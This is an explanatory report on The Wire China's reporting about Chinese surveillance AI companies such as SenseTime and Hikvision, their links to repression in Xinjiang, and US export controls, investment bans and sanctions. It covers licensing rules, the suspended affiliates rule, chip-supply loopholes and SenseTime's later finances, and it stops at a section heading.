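# The Wire China on Chinese surveillance AI companies and US sanctions

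## The Wire China, the blacklisted companies and the US restrictions

The Wire China is an online news magazine about Chinese business, published since April 2020. Its founder, David Barboza, won two Pulitzer Prizes while he was Shanghai correspondent for The New York Times. By its own account, the magazine publishes 45 issues a year. Each has a cover story of about 3,000 words, for which the editors would like reporters to hear from at least 25 people. Each issue also has a news analysis, a question-and-answer interview, opinion columns and "The Big Picture", a page of charts and data on a single subject. Most of this is for paying subscribers only.

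Since its second month, The Wire China has reported on Chinese companies that sell face recognition, voice recognition and cameras. The US government has restricted trade with these companies over their alleged part in the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region of north-west China. Different reporters wrote the articles, and the magazine has no single stated position on the restrictions.

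The Wire China has a sister business, WireScreen, with a commercial interest in the US restrictions. WireScreen, founded in 2019, collects Chinese business registrations, shareholder disclosures, court filings and procurement notices, and uses them to work out who owns whom. Barboza's *A News Startup Focuses on Making a Business out of Reporting* traces the idea to a reporter's question about what to do with the notes and documents left over from years of work. The Wire Digital, a New York company that Barboza co-founded, owns both the magazine and WireScreen, and both the magazine's reporters and paying clients can use WireScreen's data. WireScreen's *About Us* names federal agencies, defence contractors and global companies "enforcing export controls, sanctions, and investment compliance". Such clients need the product more as Washington restricts more companies and as those companies become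 harder to identify.

According to The Wire Digital's *Conflict of Interest Statement* (2024), the magazine and WireScreen have separate employees and management, the magazine's journalists do not know who WireScreen's customers are, and WireScreen's staff have no influence over coverage. Still, Barboza is both the magazine's founder and WireScreen's chief executive. His dual role is no reason to distrust an article about a camera maker, but it matters when a headline number about the reach of US sanctions matches one from WireScreen, as happened in 2025.

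### The four companies

SenseTime makes computer vision software, which identifies faces, people and objects in images and video. A group of university researchers around Tang Xiao'ou founded it in 2014. When Hawkins (2020) profiled it for The Wire China in *Banned, But Not Broken*, it was a private company worth more than $7 billion, and its backers included Alibaba and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since December 2021.

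Three graduates of Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Megvii in 2011. It also sells face recognition, best known under the name Face++. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group became its largest outside shareholders. In 2020, Feng and Xue put its value at $4 billion in *China's AI unicorns overcame US tech ban but face bigger challenge*.

Hikvision makes cameras and recorders and is the world's largest supplier of video surveillance equipment. It grew out of a state research institute in Hangzhou in 2001, and the state-owned defence electronics group CETC controls it.

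iFlytek makes speech recognition and translation software; Liu Qingfeng and fellow students founded it in Hefei in 1999. Its shares trade in Shenzhen, and the state-owned telephone operator China Mobile is its largest single shareholder.

Police and local governments were major customers of this industry. Surveillance accounted for 53.8 percent of all AI-powered applications in China in 2019, according to Feng and Xue.

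### Xinjiang

From 2017 the Chinese government detained more than a million Uyghurs and members of other minorities in "re-education" camps, without any court process. Amy Lehr and Mariefaye Bechrakis describe the system in *The United States Blacklisted 28 Chinese Entities over Repression of Muslim Minorities*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They report abuses ranging from brainwashing to torture.

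Surveillance helped the police decide whom to detain. Face-recognition cameras monitored streets and public buildings. At checkpoints, officers compared people's faces with their identity cards, and in random street checks they used an app to copy messages, contacts, call logs, photographs and locations from phones. A regional police database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, pooled such records and flagged people for officers to investigate. Lehr and Bechrakis describe software that sifted masses of data for "high risk" individuals to send to the camps.

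How much each company contributed is less certain. Lehr and Bechrakis drew on press reports and hedged nearly every claim. By their account, Hikvision and its rival Dahua built a face recognition system designed to identify ethnic minorities, and began to phase it out in 2018. iFlytek supplied voiceprint technology to Xinjiang police bureaus, which allegedly used it to build biometric databases. Megvii reportedly worked with the government on software for mass surveillance. The allegation against SenseTime is the least specific to Xinjiang, since it concerns cameras and police smart glasses in China's national surveillance system. (In the same explainer, they mistakenly call Hikvision the world's most highly valued AI startup, which was SenseTime.) SenseTime strongly denied the US government's accusations in a statement to The Wire China.

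### The October 2019 listing

On October 7, 2019, the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send US-controlled goods, software or technology to the foreign organisations on this list. The decision took effect two days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which keeps the list, named the 28 in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). Twenty belong to the Xinjiang police: the regional Public Security Bureau, eighteen local bureaus under it and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight are companies: SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision, iFlytek, Dahua, the face recognition company Yitu, the phone forensics company Meiya Pico, and Yixin, which reportedly analyses data for the authorities.

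BIS said it listed all 28 because they "have been implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It distinguished only between the police bodies, which were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests, and the companies, which were "enabling" them. The legal threshold is low, since a committee of officials from several departments needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a body is involved in such activities or is likely to be. The committee can add a name to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. BIS made a joint finding about all 28 and did not publish the facts behind it for each company, which is one reason reporting on the individual companies is so important.

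Under the listing, anyone, American or not, who wants to send one of the 28 an item subject to US export regulations must first apply to BIS for a licence. The requirement covers all such items, including ordinary commercial goods and some foreign-made products with US content (generally above 25 percent of their value). It applies whether the listed body is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. For almost all items BIS set a "presumption of denial", meaning that it expects to refuse the licence. It judges the exceptions case by case, and these are mainly protective and detection equipment and medical goods such as surgical masks.

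The US government created the list in 1997 to keep American exports out of foreign weapons programmes and later widened it to cover other threats to national security and foreign policy. As Lehr and Bechrakis of CSIS point out, the Xinjiang listings were the first in which the government explicitly treated human rights as a foreign policy interest. The law did not have to change, because the phrase "foreign policy interests" was broad enough to include human rights.

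Beijing condemned the listing as interference in its internal affairs, and many people in China doubted the motive. Matt Sheehan, who has written a book on US-China technology ties, told The Wire China that it was seen there as "an attempt to undercut leading Chinese firms with a gesture to human rights". William Carter and William Crumpler argued in CSIS's *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition* that the decision was about Xinjiang "first and foremost", though they granted that it suited the Trump administration's wider aims in AI. The list supports their view at least partly, because 20 of the 28 names are police bodies, such as the Shihezi Municipality Public Security Bureau, that compete with no American company. A plan aimed purely at Chinese AI would have had little reason to include them. The other eight names are companies, and their listing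 is consistent with either explanation.

Carter and Crumpler also warned against reading the listing as an embargo. Its effect depends on how many licences BIS grants and how much a company needs American parts. They expected software developers such as Megvii and Yitu to suffer less than Hikvision, whose cameras and servers need specialised US components. They noted that Hikvision had already begun to stockpile.

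### How the lists work

The Wire China explained the Entity List in a Big Picture feature by Emma Bingham and Kara Greenberg on May 31, 2020, in the same issue as Hawkins's profile of SenseTime. The feature traces the list's growth since 1997 to "close to 1,300" entries. Almost half had addresses in Russia or China, and most were added in the previous ten years. Bingham and Greenberg point out that 1,300 overstates the number of organisations, because a company's branches and subsidiaries can each have an entry. Huawei, the telecoms company, had more than 100.

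The Wire China's account of licensing matches the official one. It says the presumption of denial "technically leaves room" for BIS to approve a sale, but that the uncertainty alone puts exporters off. William Reinsch, a trade expert at CSIS, told The Wire China that BIS approves a fairly high share of licence applications in general, partly because "Exporters avoid applications expected to be losers." Approval rates therefore don't by themselves prove that the controls are loose, since they exclude sales for which nobody applied.

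The explainer's most contentious point is that the system favours large companies. Steve Dickinson, a lawyer at Harris Bricken, said many in the technology industry believed that small and medium-sized exporters cannot bear the expense, delay and uncertainty of an application, while multinationals may win favourable treatment. Bingham and Greenberg mention a licence that Microsoft had recently received to do business with Huawei, reportedly for mass-market software. The argument about fixed costs is plausible, but one lawyer's report of industry opinion and one licence are thin evidence, and the feature gives no figures on approvals by company size.

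Other US departments keep lists of their own, and news reports often call all of them "blacklists" or "sanctions". The differences are large:

| List | Kept by | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce Department (BIS) | Sending the company US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence | Buying its products; owning its shares |
| Investment ban (the "Chinese military-industrial complex companies" list) | Treasury Department | Americans buying or selling certain publicly traded securities of the company | Ordinary trade with it |
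| SDN list ("Specially Designated Nationals") | Treasury Department | Americans having any dealings with the company, whose US assets the Treasury freezes | Only what the Treasury licenses or exempts |

An American pension fund could therefore own shares in a company on the Entity List without breaking any rule. The investment ban prohibited such holdings in some companies, and SenseTime postponed its Hong Kong share sale in December 2021 after Washington applied the ban to it. The SDN list, which US officials considered using against Hikvision, is far more severe than the Entity List or the investment ban.

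### The ownership gap and the affiliates rule

The SDN list also differs from the Entity List in how it treats subsidiaries, the subject of two more Wire China articles. When the Treasury puts a company on the SDN list, the restrictions automatically extend to any business in which that company owns at least half. The Entity List traditionally covered only the named company and its branches, and a legally separate subsidiary stayed outside unless BIS named it too. Days after the October listing, Hogan Lovells told clients in *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019) that the licence requirement did not automatically extend to parents, subsidiaries or sister companies. It still advised them to check that such a company was not acting as a front for the listed one.

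On November 1, 2020, The Wire China told a general readership that many subsidiaries and affiliates of listed companies are not on the list, and asked, "Is that a problem?" The publication also wrote that the restrictions apply only to dual-use items with military implications. That description is too narrow for the companies in the Xinjiang listing, because BIS required a licence for every item subject to its regulations.

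When BIS put the Chinese electronics company Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, the restrictions did not cover Nexperia, the Dutch chipmaker Wingtech had bought in 2019. Nexperia was a separate company in another country and BIS had not named it, so exporters could go on supplying it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap on September 29, 2025 with what it calls the affiliates rule, which automatically extended the same restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by one or more companies on the Entity List. BIS argues in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that the old standard let listed companies set up new firms to receive goods on their behalf, forcing it to respond with one notice after another. It copied the 50 percent threshold from the Treasury.

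The rule adds together the stakes of listed companies, so a business is covered if one listed company owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent. Coverage also passes down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, then B is covered and its half share is enough to cover C, even though the listed company's own economic interest in C is only a quarter. A parent does not become restricted because BIS has listed its subsidiary. This matters for SenseTime, whose entry BIS narrowed in 2020 to a Beijing subsidiary. Exporters must work out whether a business is covered, and they are liable for a violation even if it was an honest mistake.

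Noah Berman's cover story on the change, published in The Wire China on October 19, 2025, reports that the Trump administration had just increased the list "by more than 20,000 companies" (The Wire China, 2025). The magazine's newsletter that evening differs slightly, reporting that the number of Chinese companies on the list rose from about 1,400 to more than 20,000 (The Wire China, 2025).

Neither version is quite right. The BIS rule extended the restrictions to companies that are not on the list, without adding any names to it, and BIS warned exporters that the government's own screening list would no longer show every company covered. The number matches one that WireScreen (2025) announced the next day, from ownership records as of October 18, and WireScreen's count passes 20,000 only "when including closed or revoked entities". The announcement gives no total for companies still in business,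 but it reports that only about a third of the companies on the Entity List have an active subsidiary above the threshold. WireScreen sells a service for complying with the rule, so it stood to gain from a large figure.

When BIS later suspended the rule for a year, it estimated that it would receive only 245 fewer licence applications as a result. This may mean that few of the affiliates buy American goods. It may equally reflect Reinsch's point that exporters do not apply when they expect a refusal, in which case the lost trade could be far larger than the number of applications suggests. The figure of 20,000 is the number of companies the rule could reach, so it is a poor guide to how much trade the rule would stop.

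Nexperia was the best-known company affected by the change. The Wire China presents the Dutch government's seizure of control over it in autumn 2025 as a dramatic illustration of the Entity List's power. However, the threat of US restrictions was probably not the only cause of the seizure. The same newsletter reports that Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was accused of using Nexperia to help another company he controlled in Shanghai, and that a Dutch court removed him as Nexperia's chief executive.

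The rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from November 10, 2025 until November 10, 2026. Days before the rule was due to return, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China likewise extended the suspension of its own controls on 16 American organisations by two months, under an understanding reached in trade talks.

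As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule is suspended. BIS has not withdrawn or replaced it, and it will take effect again in January unless there is another extension. Under the old standard, which applies for now, a subsidiary that BIS has not named can buy American goods without an Entity List licence, even if a listed company owns all of it, as long as it is not buying on its parent's behalf.

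## SenseTime after the Entity List

SenseTime had been on the Entity List for less than eight months when Hawkins published *Banned, But Not Broken*, The Wire China's cover story of May 31, 2020. She asked what the listing had done to the company. The answer, in the line under her headline, was "Not as much as you'd think." SenseTime's later filings mostly support that answer, but they correct one of her figures and are hard to reconcile with what the company told her about Xinjiang.

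### The Xinjiang record

Much of Hawkins's evidence on Xinjiang concerns two joint ventures that SenseTime had left before the US added it to the Entity List. One was SenseNets, formed with the video processing company NetPosa. SenseTime sold its 49 percent stake in 2018 "out of business considerations", according to a spokesperson. Victor Gevers, a Dutch hacker who looks for privacy breaches, later discovered that SenseNets had left personal data unsecured on the internet for months. The data included the ethnicity and tracked locations of more than 2.6 million people in Xinjiang, 28 percent of whom were Uyghurs. Gevers told Hawkins that it was clearly a security database.

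This links SenseNets, which SenseTime partly owned, to the tracking of people in Xinjiang. The evidence about SenseTime itself is weaker, because Hawkins does not establish whose software produced the records or whether SenseNets collected them while SenseTime was still a shareholder.

The other venture, Tangli Technology, provided data analysis and surveillance for the Xinjiang police. Fortune (2021) reported that SenseTime sold a 51 percent stake in Leon Technology, a surveillance firm in Xinjiang, six months before the listing. This is probably the same deal under a different name. If so, SenseTime majority-owned a supplier to the Xinjiang police until spring 2019, a closer connection than SenseNets.

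Elsewhere in China, SenseTime acknowledged working with the police. It told The New Yorker so in 2018, and a month before the listing its chief executive, Xu Li, told Bloomberg News that police used its technology but bought it through third parties. Josh Chin and Liza Lin of The Wall Street Journal visited the company's showroom in 2017 and described the visit in Barboza's *Josh Chin & Liza Lin on How China Developed its ‘All-Seeing’ Surveillance State* (2022), an interview about their book on Chinese surveillance. A wall-sized screen showed the street outside, and the software drew a box around every passing pedestrian, bicycle and car, with labels such as "red shirt" or "green Toyota". Staff told them that social media companies bought the technology, but that its biggest users were police bureaus, which were catching criminals with it in cities such as Chongqing and Hangzhou.

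SenseTime was much firmer with Hawkins about Xinjiang, denying that it did business with security forces there and insisting that nobody had used its technology in the region. Yet in its December 2021 share prospectus, the company acknowledged "previous sales to customers in Xinjiang", which it said had complied with Chinese law. According to *Chinese AI group SenseTime postpones IPO following US sanctions*, a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA, sales in Xinjiang peaked at 0.6 percent of revenue in 2019, and there were none in the first half of 2021. Based on SenseTime's reported 2019 revenue, that peak was about 18 million yuan, or $2.6 million.

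That is a tiny part of the business, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the technology was not used in Xinjiang. The narrower denial, about security forces, could still be true, since the figures do not identify the customers. The figures may also omit some sales. If a contractor in another province bought the software and installed it for a Xinjiang police bureau, SenseTime might not have counted the bureau as its customer.

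The US Treasury made a more specific allegation when it applied the investment ban in December 2021. According to KrASIA, it said that a subsidiary, Shenzhen SenseTime, had developed face recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. The Treasury did not say who used the programs. SenseTime called the allegations unfounded.

### How American chips could still reach SenseTime

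Chinese police surveillance used a lot of American hardware. Hawkins cites a study by IPVM, a US publication on the video surveillance industry, which found at least eight Chinese police projects that requested technology to detect Uyghurs. Their servers were similar to those SenseTime used and ran on chips from companies such as Intel and Nvidia. Lin told Barboza that she and Chin had read hundreds of government contracts and found that buyers often named the part they wanted, such as a Seagate hard disk or a particular Intel or Nvidia chip. She also said that many American companies were marketing their chips to the police.

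Lin also said that about half of 37 Chinese companies honoured by an industry association for "Safe Cities" work had some supply chain relationship with American companies. That figure is less informative, because her examples included an investment firm, Silver Lake, and a Japanese company, SoftBank.

The Entity List should have cut SenseTime off from American chips, but Mark Li, a semiconductor analyst at Bernstein Research, told Hawkins that US suppliers "find ways to partially circumvent the ban". Her article describes stockpiles, resellers and the 25 percent rule.

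Xu Bing, a SenseTime board member, told Hawkins that the company had been preparing for sanctions for some time and had "a sufficient level of hardware reserve". The company would not say how long the reserve would last. Its accounts are consistent with Xu's claim. *Business*, a chapter of SenseTime's August 2021 draft prospectus, reports inventories, mainly servers and other devices, of 117 million yuan at the end of 2018, 430 million a year later and 716 million at the end of 2020. Inventories grew sixfold in two years, while annual revenue did not quite double. Some of this stock was for customers' orders, but SenseTime also said that it stored strategic materials in case of a shortage.

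Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, believed that some companies on the Entity List were buying American chips from foreign middlemen, whom he called "unofficial resellers". Such sales would break the rules without a licence, because the licence requirement still applies when American goods pass through intermediaries. Triolo was speaking of listed companies in general, and Hawkins gives no example involving SenseTime.

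**The 25 percent rule.** A product made outside the United States generally needs a licence only if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. Suppose that a Taiwanese manufacturer builds a $10,000 server for SenseTime:

- If the server contains $2,000 of controlled US chips, the US share is 20 percent, and the manufacturer can ship it without a licence under this rule.
- If it contains $3,000 of those chips, the share is 30 percent. The manufacturer needs a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

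The rule depends on the price of the whole machine as well as the price of the chips. If the manufacturer puts the same $3,000 of chips into a $12,000 server, their share is exactly 25 percent and the rule no longer covers the server.

Hawkins points out that companies such as Nvidia design their chips in the United States but have them made by contractors such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). These companies could therefore avoid the ban by claiming that American inputs make up less than 25 percent of the chips' value. Doug Fuller of City University of Hong Kong called this a "very large loophole".

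Her account is right in outline, but it leaves out two details. Only controlled content counts toward the US share, meaning parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination country. An expensive American part that anyone may ship to China adds nothing to that share, so the loophole is wider than she suggests. But the regulations also cover foreign goods that are the "direct product" of certain controlled American software or technology, as SenseTime explains in the prospectus chapter *Risk Factors*. These goods are covered whatever their share of American parts, so a low input value would not always exempt a chip that Nvidia designed and TSMC made.

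SenseTime did keep getting hardware, though none of the evidence above proves that a particular chip reached it by a particular route. The prospectus's *Summary* chapter puts the company's total computing capacity at 0.7 exaFLOPS at the end of 2019, 0.8 a year later and 1.2 in mid-2021 (one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second). Capacity grew slowly in the first full year after SenseTime was put on the Entity List, then faster.

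### One listed subsidiary

In 2020 SenseTime gained a simpler way to buy American goods, without middlemen or calculations, when BIS changed the name in the Entity List entry from SenseTime to Beijing SenseTime, one of the group's subsidiaries. Axios' *Chinese tech firm sidesteps sanctions* (2021) called this "a subtle tweak" and credited IPVM with first spotting its importance in SenseTime's 672-page draft prospectus.

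SenseTime's American law firm, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, advised that the restrictions applied only to Beijing SenseTime, and that suppliers could keep selling US goods to the rest of the group as long as nobody passed them on to the listed subsidiary. Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* described this as narrower than how the listing was generally understood. Biometric Update's *SenseTime sources legal opinion suggesting limits to US sanctions* reports an opposite reading from Bloomberg, that BIS had added a longer name in 2020 and might have brought more of the group under the ban.

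BIS guidance quoted in SenseTime's *Supplemental Prospectus* (2021) supports the law firm's general point that a listing does not automatically apply to a company's parent or sister companies. The suspended affiliates rule would not change that.

In the draft prospectus, SenseTime told investors that being on the Entity List "has not had any material adverse impact on our business". It admitted that some suppliers would no longer sell it network switches, desktop computers or 3D design software, but described the sums involved as insignificant. It also reported that no important investor, customer or supplier had left because of the listing.

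SenseTime was trying to sell shares at the time and had good reason to play the problem down. Still, the banks sponsoring the sale agreed with its assessment, and the details are consistent with Hawkins's reporting from a year earlier. Being on the Entity List did burden the company. SenseTime set up a compliance department and asked all suppliers, including those of its companies not on the list, to confirm whether their goods fell under US rules. It also planned to ask BIS to remove Beijing SenseTime from the list. It warned in *Risk Factors* that a long stay on the list could leave it unable to compete in some lines of business, because the listed subsidiary would have no access to new American technology.

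When Barboza asked whether the Entity List had been effective, Lin said it was "hard to tell" because the supply chain is murky. Chipmakers, she said, always argue that they cannot work out who the final user is. She cited SenseTime as an example of a workaround: American companies could not sell to its Beijing subsidiary but could sell to others in the group. She still thought the sanctions sent a clear political message about Xinjiang.

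Uyghur activists quoted in Hawkins's article had already disagreed about the value of that message. Nicole Morgret of the Uyghur Human Rights Project called the sanctions the most concrete response to the crisis so far. Otkur Arslan, an activist in the Netherlands, thought they were "symbolic at best" because SenseTime was only one of many suppliers. He had seen no improvement in Xinjiang.

### The gifts to MIT

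Americans still took SenseTime's money after the company was put on the Entity List. In February 2018 SenseTime had become a partner in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's "Quest for Intelligence", an AI research programme. SenseTime's founder, Tang Xiao'ou, had earned his doctorate at MIT in 1996. The alliance funded 27 research projects involving about 50 faculty members.

MIT did not announce the size of the pledge, but Hawkins pieced together much of it. SenseTime made three donations in 2018 through the MIT Hong Kong Foundation, and MIT's disclosures to the government show three donations from that foundation totalling $8.5 million. A person familiar with the matter said a fourth gift, in 2019, was between $1 million and $4 million. MIT told her that the four gifts made up more than half of the pledge, which would put the total below $25 million.

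After the listing, MIT said it would review the relationship, but it told The Wire China it would not return the money. Richard Lester, its associate provost, argued that the gift came without restrictions, that MIT's own faculty had chosen the projects, and that the university owned any intellectual property. The results would also be open for anyone to read. These terms address the worry that SenseTime was buying private access to research, but not the ethical objection to taking money from a company that the US government had linked to repression. SenseTime could also use the open results like everyone else. Matt Sheehan, who writes about US-China technology ties, told Hawkins that the United States has no clear mechanism for blocking the exchange of ideas.

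### Revenue, decline and a change of strategy

Hawkins also used SenseTime's sales as evidence that the listing had done little harm. She cited an estimate from PitchBook, a financial data company, of about $750 million in revenue for 2019. The prospectus gives 3.03 billion yuan, or roughly $440 million at that year's exchange rate, so PitchBook's figure was about 70 percent too high. She was right that revenue had risen sharply, but the listing took effect in October 2019 and could have affected less than three months of that year's sales, so later years are a better test. The figures below come from SenseTime's *Annual Report 2022* and, for 2023, from its next annual report.

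| Year | Revenue (million yuan) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,853 | |
| 2019 | 3,027 | +63% |
| 2020 | 3,446 | +14% |
| 2021 | 4,700 | +36% |
| 2022 | 3,809 | −19% |
| 2023 | 3,406 | −11% |

By August 2025, The Wire China was asking whether SenseTime could make a comeback. Rachel Cheung's article opens with two meetings between Xi Jinping and leading entrepreneurs. At the first, in 2018, Tang sat front and centre. At the second, in February 2025, nobody from SenseTime was to be seen. The magazine's newsletter introducing the article, The Wire China's *SenseTime attempts a comeback* (2025), reports that the company lost ground to rivals as it struggled with a human rights controversy, US sanctions, shifts in technology and Tang's death at 55. (The newsletter calls Tang the chief executive, a post that Xu Li held.)

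The Entity List is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall in revenue. Sales grew in each of the first two full years after the listing and began to fall only in 2022. The investment ban roughly coincided with the decline, but it does not stop anyone from buying SenseTime's software. US controls on advanced AI chips, which began in October 2022, may have hurt more, but they applied to all of China and would have affected SenseTime even if it had not been listed.

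Tang's death does not explain the fall either, because revenue had already been falling for two years when he died in December 2023. It was still a serious blow, since he controlled about 70 percent of the votes at shareholder meetings and the prospectus had called his vision "indispensable". Chan and Cheng, in *China ‘AI dragon’ SenseTime plunges* (2023), reported the steepest fall in the company's shares for more than a year.

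SenseTime's dependence on local governments probably matters more than either. Its "Smart City" business, which sells monitoring software mainly to public authorities, brought in more than 47 percent of revenue in the first half of 2021, according to The Standard's *Testing time for SenseTime IPO*. These customers paid late. In *Risk Factors*, SenseTime reported that they owed it 2.1 billion yuan at the end of 2020, up from 0.5 billion two years earlier, and said that cities had diverted their budgets to the pandemic. Caixin's *China’s Facial Recognition Giant Changes Focus as the AI Race Speeds Up* (2025) also blames the pandemic, along with China's economic slowdown. By 2023 Smart City accounted for less than 10 percent of revenue. SenseTime attributed the drop to its strategic pivot, which is believable, though the unpaid bills would have given it a strong reason to pivot.

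SenseTime shifted towards generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and images. SenseTime (2025) reported revenue of 2.4 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, up 36 percent on a year earlier. Generative AI revenue grew by 73 percent to 1.8 billion yuan, about three quarters of the total. The company's net loss narrowed by 40 percent to 1.5 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *Nvidia's China Revenue Share Plummets to Below 6% Amid US Curbs* (2025). Sales were recovering, but SenseTime could still be losing market share if its rivals were growing faster.

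Computer vision, the business that put SenseTime on the Entity List, had become a sideline. SenseTime said the segment had "re-ignited its growth curve", citing better cash flow and more overseas orders, but Caixin reported that the segment's revenue fell. The company calls its new strategy "1+X", where "1" is the core business and "X" is its ventures in four specialised fields. Zhang (2025) reports that SenseTime now lists these ventures separately in its accounts.

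SenseTime has also been moving towards Chinese chips. Zhang describes a cluster of 5,000 of them running at 80 percent utilisation, and in October 2025 the company signed a partnership with the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon, according to DigiTimes' *News tagged SenseTime*. Hawkins wrote in 2020 that the export ban could speed up China's efforts to make its own semiconductors. Sheehan told her he "wouldn't bet against China's ability to develop good-enough replacements", given time.

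## Hikvision and the threat of full financial sanctions

SenseTime sells mostly software, mostly to customers in China, so the United States could hurt it mainly by cutting off its supplies. Hikvision sells cameras and recorders in more than 150 countries, including the United States. Governments can therefore also pressure it by stopping people from buying its products, which the Entity List does not do.

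### The 2018 procurement law

Congress restricted purchases from Hikvision more than a year before the Xinjiang listing. A defence law of August 2018 stopped federal agencies from buying video equipment made by Hikvision, Dahua and three other Chinese companies, and from doing business with contractors that used such equipment. *Keeping Close Watch* (Reale, 2020), an article in The Wire China, attributed the law to reports of cyberattacks and the growing threat from China. Congress was worried about espionage in federal buildings, not about Xinjiang. The article also questioned, in its subheading, whether the government could really ensure compliance.

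Eleven months later, The Intercept published an investigation with IPVM suggesting that it could not. The reporters found in public purchase records that the Air Force, the Army, the Navy, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Office of the Secretary of Defense had bought banned equipment under other brand names. IPVM identified the real manufacturers by comparing the equipment's casings, ports and software with those of Hikvision and Dahua models, and sometimes by taking cameras apart.

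The Army bought a Dahua recorder sold under the brand Amcrest. A spokesman said the recorder stored video of fish at a project near Walla Walla, Washington, and that the buyers had not seen the brand or the reseller on any list of prohibited companies. Another reseller sold the Air Force two Hikvision camera systems. One vendor mistook IPVM for a dealer and asked it to help supply four Hikvision-made cameras for the US embassy in Venezuela.

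The government relied on vendors in its online marketplace to certify that their own goods were legal. Denise Buczek, who consults for these vendors, said that when a reseller passes itself off as the manufacturer, "nine times out of 10" the agency running the marketplace does not investigate. The purchases show that the ban was easy to evade, but not how often agencies broke it. Several of the clearest examples involve Dahua rather than Hikvision. The Intercept pointed out that the US government had published no evidence of either company spying on its customers.

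### What an SDN listing would have done

In May 2022, news reports said that the Treasury was considering putting Hikvision on the SDN list, its harshest sanction. About a week later, Katrina Northrop wrote in "The Hikvision Tipping Point", published by The Wire China, that a listing would effectively end Hikvision's presence in the United States and could end its rapid expansion abroad. No major Chinese technology company, including Huawei, had ever been on the list.

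Northrop used three figures to show what was at stake. The first, from WireScreen, was that the Chinese state owned 42 percent of Hikvision. This is still accurate. Hikvision's third-quarter report (2026) names three shareholders from the CETC group with 37.28, 2.71 and 1.97 percent, or about 42 percent in total. The group lacks a majority, but the largest other shareholder has only 10.5 percent.

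The second figure was 4.8 million Hikvision camera networks outside China, 607,000 of them in the United States. It comes from Top10VPN's *Global Locations of Hikvision & Dahua Surveillance Cameras*, which used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, in September 2021. The study counted internet addresses, each of which can have one camera or dozens behind it, so the number of cameras is probably several times larger. Northrop also cites Top10VPN for the claim that 65 percent of surveyed British city councils used Hikvision products. *Surveillance Tech Series* (Setiwaldi 2023), a briefing for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, gives a similar percentage for Hikvision and Dahua together, so Hikvision's own share may have been lower.

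The third was that 27 percent of Hikvision's 2021 revenue came from abroad. Its total revenue that year was 81.4 billion yuan, so foreign sales were about 22 billion yuan, or $3.2 billion.

Much of that money would have been at risk, including revenue from countries with no sanctions of their own. In *U.S. Sanctions on Hikvision Would Dangerously Escalate China Tech Tensions* (2022), Jon Bateman, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the strictest version of the sanctions would penalise anyone in the world who sent Hikvision money or property, as long as the transaction had some connection to US jurisdiction. Using dollars can be enough to create that connection. A Brazilian distributor that paid for cameras in dollars would probably send the payment through an American bank, which would have to block it. Reputable international banks might refuse to handle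 Hikvision's money at all, and many companies would stop dealing with Hikvision to be safe, even where the law let them continue.

Hikvision's sales in China were less exposed because customers there could keep paying in yuan. Bateman thought a listing might be fatal but admitted it had few precedents. The closest were the listings of Russian companies such as Sberbank, which claimed to have adapted.

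### The argument over the listing

Bateman opposed the listing, even though he thought Hikvision arguably had the worst human rights record of any globally recognisable Chinese technology company. He told Northrop that it raised "uncomfortable questions about the stopping point". Members of Congress would soon want Dahua, iFlytek, SenseTime and Megvii, which faced similar accusations, on the list too. If officials refused, they would have to explain what made Hikvision different, and Bateman thought they were bad at explaining such distinctions.

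He worried more about how others would react. Beijing might freeze an American company's assets in China. Businesses unsure where Washington would stop might cut ties between the two countries in advance, including ties that benefited the United States. He told Northrop he feared a "runaway decoupling" that Washington might be unable to stop. He also doubted that sanctions on one company would change Beijing's policy in Xinjiang, and preferred tighter export controls on goods that need continuing technical support, such as business software.

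Ivan Kanapathy, a former China director at the National Security Council, was less troubled by the precedent. He pointed out that export controls had already set a similar one, with dozens of Chinese companies now on the Entity List over human rights. If the SDN list were used the same way, he said, Hikvision would "naturally be the first" because its role in Xinjiang was so well documented. His argument leaves open Bateman's question about who would come next.

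Charles Rollet, an analyst at IPVM, thought a listing would end Hikvision's decade of growth. But American cameras generally cost more, so he expected other Chinese companies, such as Uniview and Dahua, to benefit most. That weakens the human rights case for a listing, since Dahua faces similar accusations over Xinjiang.

Hikvision told The Wire China that the reports were unverified and that any sanction "should be based on credible evidence and due process".

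### The evidence from Xinjiang

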